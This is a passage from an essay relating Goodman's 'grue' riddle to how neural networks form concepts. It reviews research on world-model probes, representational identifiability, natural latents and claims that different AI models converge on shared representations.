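3. Adapt a copy of the trained network to this dataset, and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random outputs and a fresh copy each time. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
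5. Check whether the copies give the same answer to inputs in the same state, and tend to give different answers to inputs in different states.

Step 5 needs both checks because a network that always output 0 would pass the first. Each small dataset, like the dealer's emeralds, does not determine the correct output for most cases, so the copies' outputs on those cases show which groupings the network projects.

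One of their test problems, the lattice, is an example. Something moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and the network receives only the list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2, so they represent the same state. Suppose a dataset assigns the label 1 to that position and includes only the first list. A network that groups lists by position will output 1 for the second list as well.

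The other test problem was Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board. The state is the whole board, and the network again sees only the moves. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move and compared them with untrained ones. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network | Lattice: same state treated alike | Lattice: different states kept apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states kept apart |
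|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM (an older design), trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer design), trained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The trained networks' top predictions were always legal moves on the lattice and were legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. But learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer any better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at distinguishing different boards.

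The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, and the scores support this. The trained transformer scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers adapted a network to draw the board, it often got tiles wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

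Grouping boards by their legal moves would seem odd to an Othello player, because two boards with the same legal moves may be winning for different players, but it is sensible for the task the network was trained on. The network also encoded more about the board than its probe scores indicate. When Vafa and colleagues adapted transformers to report whether black or white had more tiles, the one already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

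### The five laws of gravity

For orbits, the state is continuous and consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore used outputs that varied smoothly with the state, and compared the network with a learner given the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

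They also tested the network on the force between a planet and its sun, which in Newton's theory is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After the researchers adapted the network using the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then adapted it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the program was applied to the predictions of a simple learner that was given the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

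The network did badly even when it did not need to know the planets' masses, which it may have had no way to learn because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got nearly identical results.

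The search always returns a formula, and if the network's predictions are poor, it may fit a different formula to the errors in each sample. So the five formulas are good evidence that the adapted network did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it followed five other laws.

A small test on general language models is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. They asked for the force at the other times, without telling the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models could certainly state Newton's law if asked, but the test measured whether they would recognise it in unlabelled numbers.

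The orbit network predicted orbits correctly, so it is closer to a speaker who uses unusual basic terms than to someone who projects "grue". But Kepler had no law of gravity either, and nobody calls his ellipses gerrymandered. A low score on the probe does not show whether the network lacks the concept of force or has a strange concept in its place.

### Testing for grue before t

The probe's main advantage is that it can reveal a difference between predictors while they still agree on the task they were trained for. Suppose an investigator in 2029 wants to know whether a network groups stones by greenness or by grueness. The two groupings are identical for stones observed before t, so the network must get the same score for both. But if the network has an input for the date of first observation, she can enter 2031. She adapts copies of the network to small datasets of old stones, labeled,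 for example, 1 for green and 0 for blue, and then gives the copies a green stone dated 2031. If they mostly output 1, the network projects "green".

From this she could learn what the network is likely to do after t, without waiting for t. She would not learn which prediction will be right, since the test uses no real stone from 2031. The test also depends on her thinking to vary the date. A network might instead change its answers with the colour of a corner pixel or the brand of camera, and she would not notice if she kept that constant in all her tests.

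Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that an investigator has to supply the world model. A low score shows that the network groups cases differently from that model, but not how it groups them. They found the grouping by legal moves because they had thought of it and could test it, and they call for methods that would construct a network's implicit world model automatically. Such methods are needed most for gerrymandered concepts, because people are least likely to propose those themselves.

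## If two predictors agree on every prediction, can their concepts still differ?

Mr. Grue and the dealer differ in both their words and their predictions. Suppose Mr. Grue has a sister who uses his words but shares the dealer's predictions, so she expects emeralds observed before t to be grue and all others to be bleen. No emerald can prove the sister right and the dealer wrong, or vice versa.

Goodman saw nothing wrong with speaking this way. In 1978 he held that physicists could describe the world equally well in words that stand to "mass" and "charge" as "grue" stands to "green". Sider (2013) disagrees in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*. He thinks only some concepts match the world's structure. On his view, the sister's account of emeralds can be true, and even equivalent to the dealer's, but still be a worse description because its structure doesn't match the world's.

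Sider discusses an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr that helps explain what it takes to keep the same predictions. Let the mass* of a thing be the seventeenth root of its mass. If a physicist replaces "mass" with "mass*" in all her statements, many of them become false. A proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron but only about 1.56 times its mass*. To keep predicting correctly, she has to write "mass* to the seventeenth power" wherever she wrote "mass" before. The sister similarly has to mention t whenever she makes a general claim about the colour of emeralds.

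Sider proposes judging a set of concepts together with the best theory that uses them, and preferring the pair whose laws are simplest and predict the most. The sister accepts the same facts as the dealer, including those about stones found after t, but only the dealer can state them in one short law. So when people agree about the future, simplicity gives them a reason to prefer "green". It gave no such reason in the original riddle, because Mr. Grue's law was as short in his words as the dealer's was in hers.

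### The same predictions from different numbers

Computer scientists study a similar question about networks under the name "identifiability". A model's internal variables are identifiable when its predictions determine them, up to a stated class of harmless changes. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate such a change with colour. A program that draws pictures can store each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and brightness. The pictures are identical either way, so nobody can tell from them which numbers the program used.

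Many classifiers and language models share a final step for which we can write down the harmless changes exactly. The network turns an input x into a list of numbers, f(x). It also has a list of the same length, g(y), for each possible output y, such as a label or the next word. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, f(x)·g(y). The probability of y is then

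p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′.

The lists affect the probabilities only through these products. Now take any invertible matrix A, replace every f(x) with Af(x), and replace every g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), the inverse transpose of A times g(y). The new score is

(Af(x))·((A⁻¹)ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y) = f(x)·g(y),

so every probability stays the same.

Suppose a network labels stones green, blue or red, using two numbers for each stone and two for each label. Let A replace a stone's first number with the sum of its two numbers and keep the second the same. The inverse transpose of A then keeps each label's first number the same and subtracts it from the second.

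| | Original network | Recoded network |
|---|---|---|
| Stone 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Stone 2 | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Label "green" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Label "blue" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Label "red" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scores of stone 1 for green, blue, red | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Scores of stone 2 for green, blue, red | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |

Both networks give stone 1 a 67% chance of being green, 24% of being blue and 9% of being red. In the original network, the first internal number measures how much a stone looks green rather than red. In the recoded network, the first internal number is 3 for both the greenish stone and the bluish one, so an investigator who looked only at that number would group them together.

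### When predictions fix the representation

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that others had proved earlier about when these linear recodings are the only possible ones. The theorem requires a diversity condition: a network's lists for different inputs must vary in every direction of the space they occupy, and so must its lists for different labels. If one network meets this condition, and a second network with lists of the same length gives the same probabilities for every input and output, then some matrix A turns one network's lists into the other's.

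The reason is that the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between two scores. In the original network above, log(p(green)/p(red)) is the stone's first number and log(p(blue)/p(red)) is its second, so the three probabilities determine both numbers. Another network with the same probabilities satisfies equations of the same form with its own label lists, so its numbers are a linear function of the same two logarithms. If "green" and "red" were the only labels, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and the predictions would not determine the numbers. A network therefore needs more labels than it has numbers in each list. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for instance, assigns probabilities to about 50,000 words and word fragments but uses at most a few thousand numbers for each input.

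The theorem rules out some grue-like recodings. Let c and s be the stone sorter's colour and time inputs, where c is +1 for green and −1 otherwise, and s is +1 before t and −1 otherwise. Grueness is then the product cs. If a network represents each stone by the list (c, s), the four kinds of stone sit at the corners of a square. Replacing c with cs leaves the two early kinds in place and swaps the two late ones. No matrix can do this, because the lists for an early green stone, (1, 1), and a late blue one, (−1, −1), add up to zero, and they would still add up to zero after multiplication by any matrix. The swap moves the late blue stone to (1, −1) and leaves the early green one at (1, 1), so their sum becomes (2, 0).

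So if two networks of this type each have a final list of two numbers per stone, satisfy the diversity condition and agree about every stone, one list cannot hold colour and date while the other holds grueness and date. This changes if the final list also includes the product, so that it reads c, s, cs. A matrix can swap the first and third entries, so the theorem allows a second network whose list reads cs, s, c. Both networks then have a number for colour and one for grueness, and neither number is more basic.

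The theorem covers only the last step before the output. A middle layer could still scramble the pair of numbers for cats and dogs, as in the earlier example, because later layers can unscramble it. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove a weaker result for these middle layers. If two trained networks compute the same outputs, their middle representations approximately match after a rotation, reflection or shift, provided that the later layers do not stretch or shrink distances much. Exchanging two neighbouring corners of a square changes some distances by a factor of about 1.41, so layers that barely change distances could not undo the exchange. It is hard to check whether a given network's layers preserve distances this closely, though some common training techniques push networks towards doing so.

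Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, which people often conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training keeps producing the same one, up to a simple change. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that produced the data. A training procedure that scrambled colour and date in the same way every time would produce a representation that was statistically but not structurally identifiable, so agreement between training runs is not evidence that the networks have found the real factors.

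A standard technique called independent component analysis can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. It looks for directions in which the numbers vary independently, and at best leaves only their order and signs undetermined. In a large network trained on microscope images of cells, it separated biological differences from differences between batches of images, rather like separating a stone's colour from the date of its discovery. But in the list c, s, cs, each number is the product of the other two, so even if the technique recovered all three, it would not reveal which one to regard as the combination.

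### Predictions that almost agree

Two trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen and colleagues ask what follows if the probabilities are only close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first network's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first network's probabilities. It is zero if the networks agree exactly.

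There is a proof that the KL divergence between two networks' predictions can be as small as one likes while their representations remain very different. In the first network, the list of numbers representing each label can be drawn as an arrow from a common centre. The arrows have equal length ρ and point in different directions, and each photograph's arrow points almost the same way as that of its correct label. The second network assigns the same arrows to the labels in a different order and moves each photograph along with its label. As ρ grows, both networks put almost all their probability on the correct label, so their predictions converge. But labels that are neighbours in one network may be far apart in the other, and for some orders no matrix can turn one arrangement into the other.

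| Length of the label arrows, ρ | KL divergence | Linear similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Linear similarity here is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the representations are linear recodings of each other.

Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two numbers in the final list showed something similar. In one network, the photographs of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, but after retraining they lay between cars and horses. The networks performed about equally well, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks didn't make nearly the same predictions. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than any value in the table. Two numbers are also very few for ten classes, and in experiments on artificial data,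 wider networks tended to learn more similar representations.

The KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to very improbable outputs. Suppose one network gives a photograph of a truck a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a horse, and another gives it 1 in 10 million. The KL divergence hardly changes, but the score for "horse" relative to "truck" differs by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the scores themselves, called logits, after shifting them to average zero for each input. Let d² be the mean squared distance between two networks' logits, m the number of entries in each list, and μ the variance of the first network's logits in the least variable of the m directions that the lists can produce. Then

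linear similarity ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ).

If m is 2, μ is 4 and d² is 0.4, for example, the similarity must be at least 0.95.

If neither network ever gives an output a probability below some τ, a small KL divergence also limits d², but only very loosely. The upper bound on d² is the KL divergence times 4(ln τ)²/τ. For τ = 1/1,000, that factor is about 191,000, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that d² is at most about 19.

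This matters when engineers train one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. In one experiment, the teacher classified bird pictures into 33 kinds, and a weighted sum of its activations could also be used to predict attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to reduce the KL divergence between their output probabilities and the teacher's learned to classify the birds, but the same method predicted the attributes from their activations little better than guessing. When students instead copied the teacher's logits, accuracy on the attributes came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's in one version of the method, though these students classified the birds slightly less well.

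However, the students that copied logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the students being compared did not match the teacher equally well. And an attribute that no weighted sum can recover might still be present in a more complicated form.

### One network, many explanations

Settling on one description of a single network can be just as hard as comparing two. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, the function that gives the stone sorter's grue bit from its colour bit and time bit. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check whether a stone is "green and early, or blue and late", following Goodman's definition. Another is to check whether it is "green or late, but not both". These methods always give the same answer through different intermediate steps.

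The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search its parts exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly without the rest, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that matched the values the units take. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

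They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that could be carrying out its steps. A match was perfect if changing the units' values always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding values in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This is a little strict, since a network could run one algorithm in two places at once, and a part that computes XOR in isolation might also do something else when the whole network is running. Still, because both algorithms have perfect matches, these tests cannot identify the one algorithm the network uses, if there is one. As the hidden layers grew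 from two units to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) takes non-uniqueness as its starting point and cites work in which changing the statistics of the inputs, but not the task, led to structurally different circuits for the same computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit about new data. Anyone who wants to predict a network's behavior from an explanation of how it works therefore faces Goodman's riddle again, this time about the network instead of emeralds.

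Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar non-uniqueness in small language models trained on ordinary text. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying the values of twelve chosen neurons from a run on the first step alone usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

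This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, and in 4 of 13 where it had been surer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so two separate groups may each have been large enough to determine the model's answer. That makes it misleading to call one group "the Simba neurons", but it doesn't show that the groups represent different concepts.

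Perhaps we should not expect a network to have a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient for a problem. If an explanation of a network only has to help people predict and control it, several explanations may be adequate.

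### The same picture, drawn differently

Convenience matters more when a network has to learn something new. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers gave the other network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the first one's picture.

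The two pictures look identical. Because the input is a position, the researchers could also draw the output of every internal unit as a picture. In the bred network, the skull's left–right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units formed a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

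The trained network is unlikely to be a simple linear recoding of a tidy one, as the recoded stone classifier was. It still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined its units in different coordinates and varied its weights in random directions. The bred network's variations do make sense to people, but this is not surprising, because people had chosen its ancestors partly for how interesting their variations looked.

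*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses a test that depends less on taste. Lehman and Stanley built one network by hand to compute |x|, the function that drops a number's minus sign and has a V-shaped graph, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They trained other networks on examples of the same function. They then retrained each network on positive numbers only, moving the slope of the V from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and back again, twenty times. The hand-built network still gave nearly the right answers for negative numbers, while the others had lost much more accuracy there. The network bred to draw a skull also did better on a similar test than networks trained to copy it.

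The advantage depended on what the networks had to learn. When the new pattern was a jagged wave without the V's symmetry, the hand-built networks forgot more than the trained ones. Lehman and Stanley also note that between −1 and 1, the V is identical to part of a repeating triangular wave. A network organised around repetition would be just as orderly as one organised around symmetry but would change differently with new training. So good internal organisation does not by itself determine which pattern a network should continue.

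Even a linear recoding can affect what a network learns next. Suppose a trainer corrects each stone classifier after seeing stone 1 by adding to its list for "green" a small multiple h of its own list for that stone. In the original network, this raises the green score of stone 1 by 5h and that of stone 2 by 4h. In the recoded network, it raises them by 10h and 11h, so the correction for stone 1 affects stone 2 more. The two networks, which agreed about every stone before the correction, now disagree. Rotations and reflections do not have this effect, which is one reason why, as Nielsen and colleagues mention, some researchers count only those as harmless.

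The same could be true of the dealer and Mr. Grue's sister. They agree about the colour of every emerald. But suppose they learn that all the green stones tested so far, which were all found before t, glow under ultraviolet light. The dealer might conclude that green stones glow, and the sister that grue stones do.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one predictor can be sure that another has its concepts in some form. Their answer does not depend on how either predictor works inside. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Two properties of a latent variable matter:

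- It mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known. Any information that one observation carries about the other is then already in the latent variable.
- It is redundant if X₁ alone is enough to determine it, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. For two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. Someone can work out the temperature from either portion, and once they know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives them almost no further information about the other.

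The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is a redundant variable, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ each carry full information about Λ′, and all the information they share has to go through Λ.

For two observations and exact conditions, the proof takes a few lines. Since Λ′ is redundant, we can compute its value from X₁ alone using one rule and from X₂ alone using another. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the results of the two rules are independent too. But the results are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

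Now suppose that Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's is any mediator. Because hers is redundant, she knows that her concept is a function of his, whichever mediator he uses. If his is also natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be guaranteed that her concept is a function of Bob's only if her latent variable is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

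The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the other is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

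This guarantee is more general than the one for networks, but it is weaker in one respect. The network theorem relates two representations by a matrix, while here the function from Bob's variable to Alice's can be arbitrarily complicated. If Bob's latent variable is the position and speed of every molecule in one portion of the gas, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have calculated the temperature. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one requires that X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that can be determined completely from either of them, and that they be independent given that quantity.

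### One bead, before and after t

We can apply the theorem to grue using a bead that is green or blue with equal probability. A photocell reads its colour once before t (X₁) and once after t (X₂). Alice and Bob both expect the bead to keep its colour, but Bob uses the colour-changing version of "grue", on which a thing is grue at a given moment if it is green before t or blue after it. Mr. Grue uses the same words as Bob but expects the bead to stay grue.

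| X₁ | X₂ | Bob's description | Probability for Alice and Bob | Probability for Mr. Grue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | grue, then bleen | 1/2 | 0 |
| blue | blue | bleen, then grue | 1/2 | 0 |
| green | blue | grue throughout | 0 | 1/2 |
| blue | green | bleen throughout | 0 | 1/2 |

For Alice, the bead's colour is a natural latent. She can learn it from either reading, and once she knows it, she learns nothing more from the readings. For Bob, the natural latent is whether the bead is "grue, then bleen" or "bleen, then grue". As the theorem requires, each of these variables determines the other, so Alice and Bob sort beads into the same two groups.

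The theorem doesn't settle whether "green" or "grue" is the basic term. Redundancy requires that the latent variable can be obtained from X₁ and from X₂, but the rules for doing so can differ. Alice can use the same rule for both readings when she states it in terms of "green", while Bob needs two rules when he states them in terms of "grue". Alice's description does better on Sider's test for this reason, but needing one rule rather than two makes no difference to whether a variable meets the conditions for a natural latent.

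Under Goodman's definition, a green stone observed before t stays grue as long as it stays green, so we need some stones that nobody observed before t to separate "green" from "grue". Suppose a photocell without a clock reads each stone twice. Alice explains the readings by the stone's colour, and Bob explains them by whether the stone is grue and whether anyone observed it before t. Bob's pair of facts mediates between the readings, so it must determine the colour, which it does. Grueness alone is not a natural latent here, because the photocell's readings do not reveal it.

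This gives colour an advantage, but only for an instrument that doesn't record the date. If the photocell also printed whether anyone had observed the stone before t, the natural latent would have four values, one for each combination of colour and date. "Colour and date" and "grueness and date" would both describe the same four values.

In each of these cases, Alice and Bob already agree about the readings after t. The theorem needs that agreement, so it does not apply to Alice and Mr. Grue. Before t, they have only X₁ and give it the same probabilities, and each has a natural latent by their own standards. Alice's is the bead's colour, and Mr. Grue's is whether the bead is grue throughout. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume agreement, which is reasonable for translating between predictors that already make the same predictions. Goodman, however, was asking what could justify Alice's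 prediction over Mr. Grue's.

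## What makes an AI's concepts coincide with human ones?

The natural latents theorem applies only where two predictors already agree and a suitable latent variable exists. Wentworth also holds the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader view that such variables usually exist. If most human concepts correspond to such variables, as temperature does, very different minds should end up using them, and a network will probably have "green" or something close to it. Other explanations attribute shared concepts more to human data, human language or deliberate training, and they lead to different expectations about cases nobody has encountered.

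### A shared world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall and have to infer what casts them, much as the networks have only pictures and text from which to infer the world.

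"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect the representations of different networks to converge. The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations can serve them all. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation for a task, and if there is only one best, they will also get closer to each other. The networks' bias towards simple functions then narrows the choice further, although which functions are simple depends on the inputs.

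Huh and colleagues measured convergence between vision and language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest representations in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest representations in a language model trained only on text. If three of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the score is 0.3. Unrelated representations would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on average. Better language models scored higher against vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

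They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, where every event gives each kind of sensor its own distinct reading. A network learns to tell pairs of readings that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network gives readings a and b lists of numbers whose product is

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two readings occur together five times as often as chance would produce, for example, the logarithm is about 1.6. These probabilities are the same whether a camera or a written record supplies the readings, so both networks arrive at the same products.

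The proof gives no advantage to "green", because a sensor for colour and date distinguishes the same four kinds of stone as a sensor for grueness and date, so both lead to the same products. The probabilities would also have to cover events after t, and no training set from before t includes any.

Several critics accept much of the convergence but reject the Platonic conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a shared structure across kinds of data but calls the appeal to an underlying reality unmotivated. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics concerns only relations between representations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too, the causes alone do not settle whether the state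 represents only dogs or dimly lit horses as well.

An internal number that has been high for every green stone before t has also been high for every grue one, so it could represent either concept. Comparing two networks does not settle which, since both may contain the same ambiguous number. Landau and Keren suggest asking what later parts of the network use the number for, and how that use contributes to success. This can distinguish the concept of a dog from that of a horse, because treating a horse as a dog leads to mistakes. It cannot distinguish "green" from "grue" before t, because until then both contribute to exactly the same successes.

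### How much do the representations agree?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike by chance for two reasons. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the vectors each network uses to represent its inputs, even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

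Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, repeating the whole search, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from measures of the overall arrangement, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other car is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both groupings are sensible, but they differ. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score between vision and language models fell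 from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections. The score between vision and language stayed steady only if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Some of their own figures don't fit this conclusion well. Within single categories of object, agreement between vision and language models about relative similarity was 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models, but across the whole collection it was only 51–58%. In line with these figures, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) concludes that vision and language models share subtle distinctions, and that these match human judgments.

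The quality of the captions matters too. Koepke and colleagues found that, among the newest language models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed better with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) recovered the trend with detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after another model cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. Agreement scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used 1,024 pairs, so the complaint about coarseness applies to them too.

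In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 scientific models, most of them models of molecules, materials and proteins. As models of materials got better at predicting energy, their representations grew more like those of the best model. On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, because they had all failed to register the differences between the structures. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they have found anything real in unfamiliar cases, which are the cases Goodman's riddle concerns.

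### Shared data and instruments

People took most of the photographs on the internet, usually at eye level and of things they thought worth photographing, and other people wrote the captions. Networks might have concepts similar to each other's and to ours because they learn from this selection.

Models might also resemble each other because engineers build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more similar than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and the shared statistics of text. This comparison is weaker evidence against shared learned concepts than it seems, because a network with random weights tends to pass on whatever similarities its inputs already have. Two such networks can therefore look alike before either has learned any concept.

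In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) more directly separated the influence of the world from that of the selection of images. They trained three copies of one vision network from scratch, each on ten million images of a different kind: ordinary photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. They then tested how well a weighted sum of each network's internal numbers predicted brain activity in people looking at ordinary pictures.

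The three networks, trained on ordinary photographs, satellite images and cell images, all became more brain-like with training, so some of the similarity does not depend on everyday photographs. The network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best. The other two matched partially in early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as edges. This is good evidence that networks learn the same low-level features from many sources of images, but much weaker evidence about concepts like "dog" or "chair". The satellite and cell networks were also at a disadvantage, because the brain recordings came from people viewing scenes unlike anything those networks were trained on.

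Humans also contribute labels. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took each word in a language model's vocabulary and calculated which direction of change in the model's internal numbers most increases its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each category in image classifiers that had never seen text. Using nearly 600 category names, they fitted a rotation from one set of directions to the other, then tested it on 120 categories they had left out.

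Adding a word's rotated direction to a classifier's internal numbers made the classifier favour the matching category, with about 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. In reverse, the figure was 20%. About two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories. Vision networks that had learned without labels showed no such match, so people's choice of categories seems to account for much of the agreement. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method needs outputs that stand for categories, and the researchers had to add these to the networks that had learned without labels.

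DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found that its internal numbers encoded many concepts that human players use. The program and human players share the rules of chess, which people invented, but nobody showed the program how people think about the game.

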